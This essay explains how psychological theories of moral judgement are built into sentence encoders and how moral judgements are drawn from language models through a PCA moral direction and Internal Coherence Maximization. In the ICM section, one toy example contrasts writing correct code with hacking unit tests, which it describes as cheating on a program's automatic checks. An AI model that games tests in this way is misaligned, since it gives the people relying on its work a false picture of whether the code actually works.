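# Building psychological theories of moral judgement into language models

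## Sentence encoders and the psychology of moral judgement

A sentence encoder is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that a computer can compare sentences by comparing their numbers. Search engines use these models to match queries with relevant pages. Researchers who study moral language use them to find which of many thousands of posts or speeches make similar moral appeals. Some train their encoders to arrange text by the categories of a psychological theory of morality, while others rely only on what a model learns from ordinary text.

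One reader agrees with the sentence "Our country should admit more refugees this year" because everyone deserves an equal chance at a safe life. Another disagrees because a community owes its first loyalty to the people already in it. *Morality is Non-Binary* (Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah, 2024) uses immigration as its example of such a clash. The debate involves both fairness and loyalty to one's own group, and each person's judgement depends on how much weight they give to each. A model could record a verdict on the sentence, such as a number between 0 for wrong and 1 for right, or it could record that fairness and loyalty are both at stake and leave the weighing to the reader.

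Computer scientists who work on moral language already divide along roughly this line. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) distinguishes moral quantification, where a system identifies features of an action or person (such as the values involved), from moral judgment, where it decides whether the action or person is moral. Kumar and Jurgens criticize many studies of moral judgment for assuming that only one action in a situation is moral and for ignoring the circumstances of the person who has to choose.

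A list of moral concerns contains more information than a verdict. Someone who knows that fairness and loyalty are at stake, and knows a reader's priorities, can make a fair guess at that reader's verdict, but nobody can work out the concerns from a score of 0.6. Listing the concerns requires first deciding what the possible concerns are, and psychologists' theories can provide that set.

### From a sentence to a vector

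Most encoders in this field are based on BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT processes a whole sentence at once and uses the context on both sides of every word (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*). The model splits the sentence into words and fragments of words and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in the larger version of BERT, and each layer adjusts every word's vector using the others. By the end, "admit" in "admit more refugees" has a different vector from "admit" in "admit a mistake".

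That still leaves one vector per word. To get a single vector for the sentence, an encoder usually averages the word vectors or keeps only the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence. S-BERT, a 2019 descendant of BERT, has extra training that makes its sentence vectors easier to compare. The encoder that Park and colleagues use turns each sentence into 1,024 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, called the embedding space.

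The usual measure of how alike two sentences are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths.

Cosine similarity can be illustrated with an encoder that gives each sentence only two numbers, the first for how strongly it appeals to fairness and the second for how strongly it appeals to loyalty. "Every applicant should have the same chance of a visa" is at (5, 0), and "We must look after our own people first" is at (0, 5). "The newcomers who work beside us are part of this town and deserve equal rights" appeals to both and is at (4, 3). All three vectors have length 5. The first and third sentences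 have a dot product of 5 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 20, so their cosine similarity is 20/25, or 0.8. For the second and third it is 15/25, or 0.6. For the first and second it is 0, since their vectors are at right angles. A sentence at (−5, 0), which rejects fairness outright, would have a similarity of −1 with the first. A sentence at (10, 0) would have a similarity of 1 with the first, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

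The same toy example shows that reducing a sentence to a single verdict loses information. Suppose a model kept only the sum of each sentence's two coordinates, as a crude score of moral approval. The visa sentence and the "our own people" sentence would both score 5, even though they have nothing in common in the two-dimensional space.

Real encoders are harder to interpret than the toy. Their 1,024 coordinates are unlabelled, and if fairness is represented at all, it probably lies along a direction that mixes many of them. Whether the distances between sentences reflect moral concerns also depends largely on what the training rewarded. An encoder that is good at capturing what sentences are generally about may well place "Our country should admit more refugees" right beside "Our country should admit fewer refugees", since the two share a topic and nearly every word.

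Park and colleagues compare two kinds of training from SimCSE, a method Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2021. Both are contrastive, meaning that they pull chosen pairs of sentences together in the embedding space and push other pairs apart. They differ in whether people choose the pairs. In the unsupervised version, nobody chooses them or tells the model what any sentence is about, morally or otherwise. Instead, the encoder processes the same sentence twice, and each time a procedure called dropout switches off a random part of the network, which produces two slightly different vectors. Training pulls these two together and pushes them away from the vectors of other sentences picked at random.

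In the supervised version people read the sentences first and attach labels, and the labels settle which pairs belong together. If the labels name moral concerns, then a sentence about equal chances for refugees moves towards a sentence about equal pay for nurses, although the two have hardly a word in common. The refugee sentence that appeals to national loyalty moves away from both. (Labels for something else do not count as supervision in this sense. The ready-made supervised SimCSE learned from pairs that people had marked as implying or contradicting each other, which is a matter of logic and leaves morality alone.)

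A theory of morality usually gets into an encoder through the labels. Somebody has to write the list that annotators choose from, and psychologists have proposed several conflicting lists.

### What the psychologists propose

Most of this research takes its list from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. Graham, Haidt and colleagues give the fullest early statement of it in *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013). They compare moral judgement to taste. The tongue has a handful of receptors, and every cuisine has to please them, however much cuisines differ. Similarly, they argue, people everywhere have a handful of moral receptors, and cultures build very different moralities on them.

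The theory consists of four claims, and Graham and colleagues would abandon it if any one of them failed. The first is that part of the moral mind is innate, meaning that it has some organisation before experience. The second is that culture then shapes this organisation. A girl who grows up in a traditional Hindu household, where bowing to elders is routine, develops a much finer sense of rank than a girl in a secular American one, though both started with the same innate organisation. The third claim is that moral judgements arrive as quick intuitions, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards to defend them. The fourth is that there are several foundations because our ancestors faced several recurrent social problems. Graham and colleagues began with the five foundations they thought had the best evidence.

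| Foundation (virtue/vice) | Ancestral problem | Present-day triggers | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Protecting children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness/cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors |
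| Authority/subversion | Getting on within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear |
| Purity/degradation | Avoiding infectious disease | Immigration, sexual conduct that people regard as deviant | Disgust |

Graham and colleagues call the last foundation sanctity, but Park and colleagues, like many computer scientists, keep the older name, purity. Researchers often divide the five into individualizing foundations (care and fairness), which protect individuals, and binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity), which hold groups together. According to the studies that Zangari and colleagues review, Western populations tend to put the individualizing foundations first, while Eastern populations spread their concern more evenly.

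For labelling, the five foundations become ten moral elements, because each has a virtue and a vice. Park and colleagues treat the vices as prohibitions, so harm means refraining from harming others and betrayal means refraining from betraying the inner circle. A tweet that condemns cruelty therefore belongs under harm, even though its writer sides with the victim.

The two readers of the refugee sentence argued from fairness and loyalty, but in the table Graham and colleagues list immigration as a trigger of purity, not of fairness or loyalty. They reason that the disgust which once protected people from disease now colours some reactions to outsiders. The sentence "Our country should admit more refugees this year" does not itself appeal to purity. A label can describe either the appeal a text makes or the reaction it sets off in a reader, and the two may differ. An encoder trained on labelled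 text learns whichever of the two the annotators had in mind.

Graham and colleagues also call their project descriptive rather than normative, meaning that it describes how people judge without saying who judges rightly. They treat their list of foundations as provisional. Haidt had already suggested liberty/oppression as a sixth, and they leave open whether the true number is five or more than a hundred. An encoder with ten elements trained into it fixes one version of that list.

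One complaint about the list is that it has no underlying principle. In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) start instead from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. In some of these situations, everyone can gain by cooperating. According to their theory, morality as cooperation, morality is the collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. They identify seven well-established types of problem and so predict seven moral domains.

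| Domain | Problem of cooperation | Virtues | Vices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Sharing resources with kin | Duty of care, special obligations to kin | Incest, neglect |
| Group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | Loyalty, unity, conformity | Betrayal, treason |
| Reciprocity | Keeping free riders out of an exchange | Trustworthiness, forgiveness | Cheating, ingratitude |
| Heroism | Settling a conflict by displays of strength | Bravery, largesse | Cowardice, miserliness |
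| Deference | Settling a conflict by giving way | Respect, obedience, humility | Disrespect, hubris |
| Fairness | Dividing a disputed resource | Impartiality, equality | Unfairness, favouritism |
| Property | Recognising who had it first | Respect for property | Theft, trespass |

Group, deference and fairness closely resemble moral foundations. Family, heroism and property have no foundation of their own, and reciprocity shares one with fairness, although reciprocity solves problems of repeated exchange and fairness solves problems of bargaining over how to divide a resource. The care and purity foundations have no matching domain. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate*, object that "care" is too generic, because it doesn't distinguish kindness to a daughter from kindness to a trading partner, and that nobody has explained how purity relates to cooperation.

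The choice between the two lists affects which moral distinctions an encoder can learn. A third reader of the refugee sentence might say "We were here first, and it is ours to share or not." Curry's scheme would class this as an appeal to prior possession, under property. An annotator with only the ten moral elements would have to label it loyalty, fairness or non-moral, and an encoder trained on those labels could not learn to distinguish it from other sentences with the same label. The two lists can also be used together. The system in *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) uses scores for the seven cooperative domains to help predict the ten moral elements.

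Other psychologists doubt that a theory of moral judgement should be a list of separate concerns. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) argue that moral judgement has one basis, perceived harm. They begin with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gish" is not a word, but readers still condemn the man because the sentence describes an agent who intentionally harms a vulnerable victim, whom they call a patient. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, had already described this pair of minds, agent and patient, as the template behind all moral judgement. In the 2018 version, people condemn an act when it breaks a norm, arouses negative feeling and seems harmful, and the more clearly the act fits the template, the more immoral it seems.

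Harm here means harm as people perceive it. Schein and Gray discuss the American campaigner Anita Bryant, who opposed gay rights in language that sounds as if it is only about purity. Bryant believed that gay rights would destroy children's souls and, through the effect on the family, bring down the nation. Schein and Gray think that people who condemn apparently harmless wrongs will generally describe a similar chain of harms when asked. They name immigration among the issues on which people disagree because the harm is indirect and hard to see. On this account, the two readers of the refugee sentence have the same kind of moral mind but see different victims.

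An encoder that followed dyadic morality would be very different from one with ten clusters. It would need to record who is acting, who suffers and how badly, which depends more on grammatical roles and degrees than on topics. Schein and Gray still accept that the foundations name different kinds of values, much as genres name kinds of music, but they deny that each corresponds to a separate mechanism in the mind. If they are right, a researcher can still use labels such as loyalty and purity to describe what a text appeals to, but would have no grounds to claim that an encoder with a loyalty region and a purity region mirrors the way people judge.

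The theories so far assume that the issue being judged is a moral one. Social domain theory, which the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s, addresses how people decide whether an issue is moral. *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments* (Turiel and Banas, 2020) separates three domains. Moral rules concern welfare, justice and rights, and they apply everywhere, regardless of what any authority says. Conventional rules, such as how to dress or how to address a teacher, keep a particular social system running smoothly, and that system can change them. The personal domain covers choices that are up to the individual as long as they hurt no one.

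The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes in detail Turiel's test for telling the first two apart. An experimenter tells a child about a pupil who hits another, or one who comes to school in pyjamas, and asks whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks why it is wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school. By the age of four, most children say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, and mention that it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas is acceptable if someone in charge permits it. Critics, including Haidt, reply that people outside the West treat a far wider range of acts the way these children treat hitting.

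Asking readers of the refugee sentence the same questions reveals a disagreement that a list of foundations would miss. One reader thinks that turning refugees away would be wrong in any country, even if the law required it. Another thinks the yearly quota is a rule that parliament may set as it likes. The second reader sees no moral question here, so he is not weighing loyalty above fairness. The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two opposites of "moral", which are "immoral" and "non-moral". Turiel's test concerns only the contrast with the non-moral. Similarly, a dataset label that marks a sentence as moral means that the sentence is about morality, not that what it expresses is morally right.

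In one experiment by Turiel and Banas, children judged it wrong to call another child stupid, but acceptable in a game whose rules called for it and whose players had all agreed to those rules. The children's judgement changed with the setting, even though the wording of the insult stayed the same. This is a problem for any sentence encoder, because a vector computed from the insult alone contains no information about the setting.

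A fifth framework covers more than morality. In *Basic Human Values*, Shalom Schwartz treats values as the criteria by which people evaluate actions, other people and events, and identifies ten that people in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Several of these, such as stimulation, are not moral concerns in any ordinary sense. The theory is distinctive because it arranges the ten in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, are compatible and those on opposite sides conflict. For example, a person who seeks power over others will find it hard to give equal weight to everyone's welfare. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divide the circle into 19 narrower values and stress that it is a continuum.

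Schwartz's circle suits an embedding space unusually well because cosine similarity depends on the angle between vectors. If an encoder reproduced the circle, neighbouring values would have a cosine near 1 and opposite values a cosine near −1, and anyone could check the predicted order against the measured angles. Moral Foundations Theory makes no comparable prediction about how far loyalty should lie from purity. The refugee sentence would lie closer to universalism for one reader and closer to security for the other, and these values are well apart on the circle. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) combined the two schemes in *VALUEFLOW*, training a single embedding space on Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, along with lists of duties and rights.

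### What a theory costs and what it buys

An encoder trained on one of these theories uses named categories, so other people can check its results. If it places the refugee sentence close to loyalty, anyone can read the sentence and the definition of loyalty and judge whether the placement makes sense. If it doesn't, they can say specifically that the model classified a remark about fairness as one about loyalty, perhaps because of the word "our". Zangari and colleagues see this openness as a reason for users to trust such systems.

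The drawback is that the theory may be wrong, and at least some of the five theories must be wrong about something. They disagree about whether property is a moral domain of its own, and about whether purity is a separate concern or a kind of perceived harm. Training does not settle these disputes, because a capable encoder can learn to sort text into almost any categories that annotators apply with some consistency. Its success shows that the labels can be predicted from the wording, but not that the categories exist in people's minds. Training also does not push the encoder to learn distinctions that the theory's list of categories leaves out.

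Training on raw text avoids having to choose a list of moral categories. If people who write about immigration argue from prior possession, the pattern is in the text whether or not a psychologist has named it. Writers on machine ethics draw a similar contrast between top-down and bottom-up design. But training on raw text produces unlabelled distances and directions, and a person has to look at examples and guess what each one means. It is also hard to tell where a judgement came from. A model that places "admit refugees" nearer to "help" than to "invade" may reflect a widespread moral view, the house style of a few newspapers, or only words that often appear together. A model without a chosen theory is not neutral either, since the people who wrote most of the text had their own moral views and nobody selected them for being representative.

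How much a psychological theory improves a sentence encoder therefore depends partly on what the encoder has already learned from ordinary text. If that text were enough for it to distinguish fairness from loyalty, labels based on the theory would add little beyond names for the two categories.

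## What models learn about right and wrong from text alone

Early evidence that ordinary text teaches a model something about morality came from encoders that gave each action a single score. In 2019 Jentzsch and colleagues turned actions into questions, such as "Should I kill people?", and compared the vector of each question with the vectors of two ready-made answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". The score was the difference between the two cosine similarities:

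$$\text{score} = \cos(\mathbf{yes},\mathbf{question}) - \cos(\mathbf{no},\mathbf{question})$$

The method averaged each score over ten wordings of the question. It gave sensible scores to verbs on their own, but it could only rate something phrased as a question with matching answers.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, removed that restriction. They looked for one line in the embedding space along which actions run from "don't" to "do", and called it the moral direction. The idea came from work on gender bias by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had found a gender direction by subtracting the vectors of paired words and looking for what the differences had in common. Good and bad actions don't come in pairs like these, so Schramowski and colleagues used a mixed set of good, bad and neutral verbs.

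### Finding the line

They started with 64 verbs, including "smile", "thank", "murder", "slander", "eat" and "travel", and put each one into ten question templates, such as "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". S-BERT, a version of BERT, turned every question into a vector. They then averaged the ten vectors for each verb, which gave 64 points in the embedding space. Because the templates were the same for every verb, the differences between the points came almost entirely from the verbs.

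The next step was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out. The first principal component is the unit vector $\mathbf{m}$ that captures the most spread:

$$\mathbf{m} = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{w}\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{64} \big(\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\big)^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the point for one verb and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average of all 64. To score a new phrase, Schramowski and colleagues took the dot product of its vector with $\mathbf{m}$, which gives its position along the line. They then divided every score by the largest absolute score, which belonged to "kill people", so that scores ran from −1 to 1.

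A toy encoder with two coordinates illustrates this. It places "kill" at (−4, 1), "steal" at (−2, −1), "greet" at (2, −1) and "help" at (4, 1), so their average is the origin. The squared first coordinates add up to 40 and the squared second coordinates to 4, so the first principal component is the horizontal axis, which accounts for 40/44 of the spread, or 91%. A new phrase at (3, 5) gets a raw score of 3, or 0.75 after division by 4, and would get the same score with any other second coordinate.

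In BERT, the first component explained 25.64% of the variation among the verbs, which Schramowski and colleagues admit is fairly low. But the second and third components had almost no correlation with people's moral answers (0.03 and −0.01), so they did not capture approval or disapproval. An older encoder, the Universal Sentence Encoder, had no dominant component. Its first component explained 12.11% of the variation and its second 7.86%.

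To test whether the line matched human opinion, Schramowski and colleagues put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and later to 234 people on a crowdsourcing site. The model's scores correlated at 0.78 with the first group's answers and 0.79 with the second's, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The table gives some of the individual scores. In the human scores, 1 means everyone answered yes and −1 means everyone answered no.

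| Action | Moral direction | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

"Killing time" is the most impressive row. The direction came from bare verbs, one of which was "kill", yet the encoder placed the harmless idiom on the other side of zero. "Eating meat" is the worst. The Darmstadt volunteers split evenly and the online group mostly approved, while the model put it next to cannibalism. (BERT's training text was mainly books and English Wikipedia, and nobody knows which passages produced that score.)

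Schramowski and colleagues also tested the moral direction on longer statements, using 966 pairs from an existing set of moral scenarios in which a small edit changes the morality of a sentence. In one pair, someone shoots at either a paper target or a person 100 feet away. Without any training on the scenarios, they could use scores along the moral direction to identify the better statement 84.16% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They also used the scores to filter the output of another model, GPT-2, by removing candidate words that would bring the text below zero. For prompts that already leaned towards abuse, this reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 0.71 to 0.31.

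### Where people made the choices

PCA receives no labels saying which verbs are good, but people chose the verbs it analyzed. Schramowski and colleagues took them from lists that the earlier question-and-answer method had ranked as clearly positive or clearly negative, and added some neutral ones. A set chosen this way varies mainly in how good or bad the verbs are, and PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most.

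The researchers checked how much the choice of verbs mattered by drawing three random sets of 64 from the thousand most common English verbs. The first components of these sets had correlations of 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01 with the human answers. In two of the three sets, then, even verbs like "consolidate", "brush" and "fold" produced a component related to approval, which suggests that the distinction between good and bad is quite prominent in BERT. A separate set of hand-picked good and bad verbs, none of them in the original set, gave almost the same direction as before (a correlation of 0.92). The direction is therefore stable only when someone chooses verbs that contrast good with bad.

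The test questions also depended on this choice. Their basic actions came from the same earlier ranking, and several, including "kill", "steal" and "greet", had helped to define the line. The 84.16% result is better evidence on this point, because other researchers wrote the sentences it is based on for a different purpose.

PCA also finds a line without labelling its ends, so a person has to look at "murder" at one end and "congratulate" at the other and decide what each end means. The ten templates mix several kinds of "should". Turiel's interviews with children depended on separating what is wrong from what is merely against the rules or bad manners. Averaging "Is it polite to …?" with "Is it allowed to …?" and "Is it okay to …?" removes that distinction before PCA begins.

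### The same line in five languages

A stronger objection is that S-BERT had not learned from text alone. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Mandarin Chinese. They first used models without S-BERT's extra training and averaged the word vectors of each sentence. Then they trained the same kinds of model on non-moral inference labels, the kind supervised SimCSE also used, with translations for the languages other than English. The table shows the correlation with the online participants' answers for models trained on one language and for XLM-R, which was trained on many.

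| Language | One-language model, text only | One-language model, with inference labels | XLM-R, text only | XLM-R, with inference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.13 | 0.86 | −0.30 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.46 | 0.76 | −0.07 | 0.77 |
| Czech | 0.07 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.74 |
| German | 0.10 | 0.84 | −0.14 | 0.81 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The moral direction barely appears until the model has been trained on the inference labels, except in Chinese and partly in Arabic. This is probably because contradictory sentences tend to share their topic and most of their words. An encoder that has to tell "She helped him" from "She refused to help him" can't rely on topic, so it has to represent more strongly the difference between doing a thing and doing its opposite. For the plain models, the moral direction was sought in the first principal component of their averaged word vectors,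 and they may well have contained the same information elsewhere.

Schramowski and colleagues compared the models in every language with the same human answers, so the high correlations may not show that speakers of different languages share a sense of right and wrong. The researchers had recruited nobody specifically from Arabic- or Czech-speaking countries. An Arabic model that agreed with these participants might reflect Arabic opinion, or just easy cases that people agree on across languages.

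When Hämmerl and colleagues moved on to film subtitles, they found that the scores depended heavily on single words. They deliberately looked at the worst disagreements, where sentences with the same meaning in two languages had very different scores. "Traitors ... like you!" scored as positive in English, probably because of "like you". XLM-R gave the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, presumably because of the English word "gift". "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!") scored 0.90 for no clear reason. Negation caused problems throughout. These examples are weak evidence about the average sentence, but they show that a model whose scores have a correlation above 0.8 with human opinion on short phrases can still misread a threat.

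### Labels that predict one another

Newer methods get judgements directly from a base model, without the verb list or the inference labels. A base model has only learned to predict text, and it answers direct questions poorly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) proposed a way around this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The model labels a set of examples, and an algorithm searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model.

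The score for a set of labels has two parts:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

The first part, mutual predictability, measures how confidently the model predicts each label $y_i$ given all the other labelled examples. The second, $I(D)$, counts logical contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant $\alpha$ sets their relative weight.

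Wen and colleagues illustrate it with two pairs of opposing claims. In the first pair, one claim is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second pair compares hacking unit tests (cheating on a program's automatic checks) with writing correct code in the same way. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would guess each label with probability 0.9 when the labels treat both honesty and correct code as harmless. The logarithms of the four probabilities then add up to −0.4. If the labels treat honesty as harmless but correct code as harmful, the two pairs don't fit the same idea, and each label might have a probability of only 0.3, for a total of −4.8. The set with the highest total is the one in which a single idea explains every label.

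With thousands of examples, there are too many combinations of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step. It starts by giving random labels to a few examples, often eight. Then it repeatedly picks an example, uses the model to find the label that best fits the others, repairs any contradictions this causes, and keeps the change if the total score improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. It can also revisit old labels, which limits the damage from a bad start. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell only moderately.

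The rule against contradictions mattered much more in some tasks than in others. Without it, giving every example the same label is an easy way to make labels predictable. This rarely happened in the task about common misconceptions, but almost always happened when the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four open base models of between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The questions were 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements from crowdworkers, assembled to train a system called Delphi. One item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. The labels ICM found agreed with the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time for every model. The chat versions of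 the same models agreed less often, even with many human-labelled examples in the prompt. Training the models on their own ICM labels worked about as well as training them on human labels, and slightly better for three of the four.

They also used ETHICS, a set of short scenarios grouped by the moral theory they draw on. The largest gain was on commonsense morality, where Mistral 7B rose from 67% to 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from 65% to 86%. On justice and on deontology, which here covers duties and acceptable excuses, Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 58% to 80%. Scores on the utilitarian items improved less, from 52% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 49% to 60% for Mistral 7B, and from 76% to 82% for Llama 3.1 70B.

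Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people, but the items suggest a simpler explanation. In one of them, both versions describe an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother. In the first he giggles whenever he is caught, and in the second he is worn out enough to nap without whining. The question is which version is more pleasant. Neither involves any wrongdoing, so a model that has learned to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour can't use that distinction to answer.

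Their third test, for bias, combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, including refugees, women, atheists and people from North Korea, to make 8,094 claims such as "Refugees have the right to defend themselves if accused of a crime". A model made an error if it failed to affirm the right. Base models made errors on 11.97% of the claims and chat models on 9.85%, but with ICM the rate was 4.1%. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

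It is hard to tell how much of this drop reflects fairer judgement. Mutual predictability rewards a model for giving similar sentences the same label, and here each right appears 213 times with only the group changed, so ICM would tend to smooth out differences between groups regardless of what the model had learned about them. Some answers counted as errors may also have been accurate. Half the claims say that people *have* a right, and a model could deny that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country because it has learned how North Korea treats them. All the models made fewer errors on the versions that said people *should have* the right.

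The benchmark scores also need careful interpretation. ETHICS used annotators from the United States, Canada and Britain, and excluded scenarios on which too few of them agreed. "Our country should admit more refugees this year" would probably have been excluded. ICM therefore did well on cases that were close to consensus among people whose writing is plentiful in the training text. ETHICS has also been public since 2020, so some of its items may have been in that text along with their answers. Wen and colleagues raise the same worry about their own tests, and say they cannot rule it out for Llama because its training text isn't public.

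### What the question gives away

ICM uses no human labels, but somebody has to write the claim at the end of each example for the model to judge. For the commonsense scenarios in ETHICS, the claim was "What I did was clearly wrong." For the justice items, it was that a statement is "a reasonable justification". Because the prompt specifies the property to judge, such as wrongness, the model does not have to discover it.

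Two of the possible sets of labels for the four claims about harmlessness are coherent. In one, honesty and correct code are harmless, and in the other, lying and cheating are. An algorithm that looked only for a pattern would have little basis for choosing between them. The model chooses the first because it has learned from ordinary text what "harmless" means. ICM works entirely by drawing out a concept that the model already has and that the prompt names.

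ICM fails if the model doesn't connect the concept with its name. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a person who likes only poems that mention the sun. They asked a model which of two poems was better, without telling it about this taste, and ICM did no better than chance. The same limit applies to moral questions, because the moral outlook of a small community, or a distinction that only specialists draw, may lack the kind of common word that a widely shared idea of wrongness has.

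Naming the concept in the prompt isn't always enough either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Unsupervised methods labelled the statements by leaning when the prompt asked for that, but most still did so when it asked for accuracy. Similarly, most methods labelled online comments by toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. The methods seem to pick up whatever stands out most to the model. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM, which takes a lot of compute, but they did test a related method that takes less and produces labels of similar accuracy. It avoided the toxicity error but, like most of the others, failed on political leaning.

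They also mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, such as typical liberal and conservative claims about what ought to be done. The scores for opinions were spread almost as widely as those for arithmetic, whereas a well-behaved method would give confident scores to the arithmetic and middling scores to the opinions. So even when an unsupervised method works well on settled cases, its confidence does not indicate whether a case is disputed.

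"Unsupervised" describes only part of the process. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the search for coherent labels unsupervised but the whole training pipeline semi-supervised. In the moral experiments, people chose the scenarios, wrote the claims, and used human labels to evaluate the result.

### Whether the direction is a moral one

A model might learn a general difference between good and bad things and apply it to everything, including actions. It would then do well on most moral tests without representing morality specifically. The verbs used to derive BERT's moral direction don't rule this out. The positive ones include "smile", "relax", "cuddle" and "enjoy", which are more pleasant than virtuous, and nearly all of the negative ones are both unpleasant and wrong. Separating pleasantness from morality would require actions like enjoying a stolen car or reporting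 a friend to the police.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether newer models have a closely related confusion, between a good deed and a good sentence, which people easily tell apart. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from terrible to admirable, and made four versions of each with more and more grammatical mistakes. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became, at worst, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." Human ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05. A second set kept the grammar constant and added an irrelevant object, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist, so that price and morality varied separately.

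Many open models confused morality with grammar. In Qwen2.5 7B, ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which has no mistakes, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with one's retirement savings. The confusion was worse for economic value, where the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings and only about 0.3 with the objects' actual prices.

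Morality distorted Qwen's ratings of grammar and price, but its moral ratings were almost unaffected by either and had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. This counts against the idea that a moral direction is just a general direction for "good", because bad grammar should then have lowered the moral ratings of kind acts.

Cho and colleagues found the same overlap inside the models. For each kind of value, they subtracted the average internal vector of bad examples from that of good ones, which gave moral, grammatical and economic directions. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the positions of the sentences along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. They then reversed the moral part of the model's internal vectors while it was rating prices. The correlation between its ratings and the true prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so moral information had been interfering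 with the ratings. Base models had the overlap too, so it can't come only from the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from the many uses of the word "good" in ordinary text. The correlation was still 0.40 when they compared sentences that were equally predictable to the model, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the overlap.

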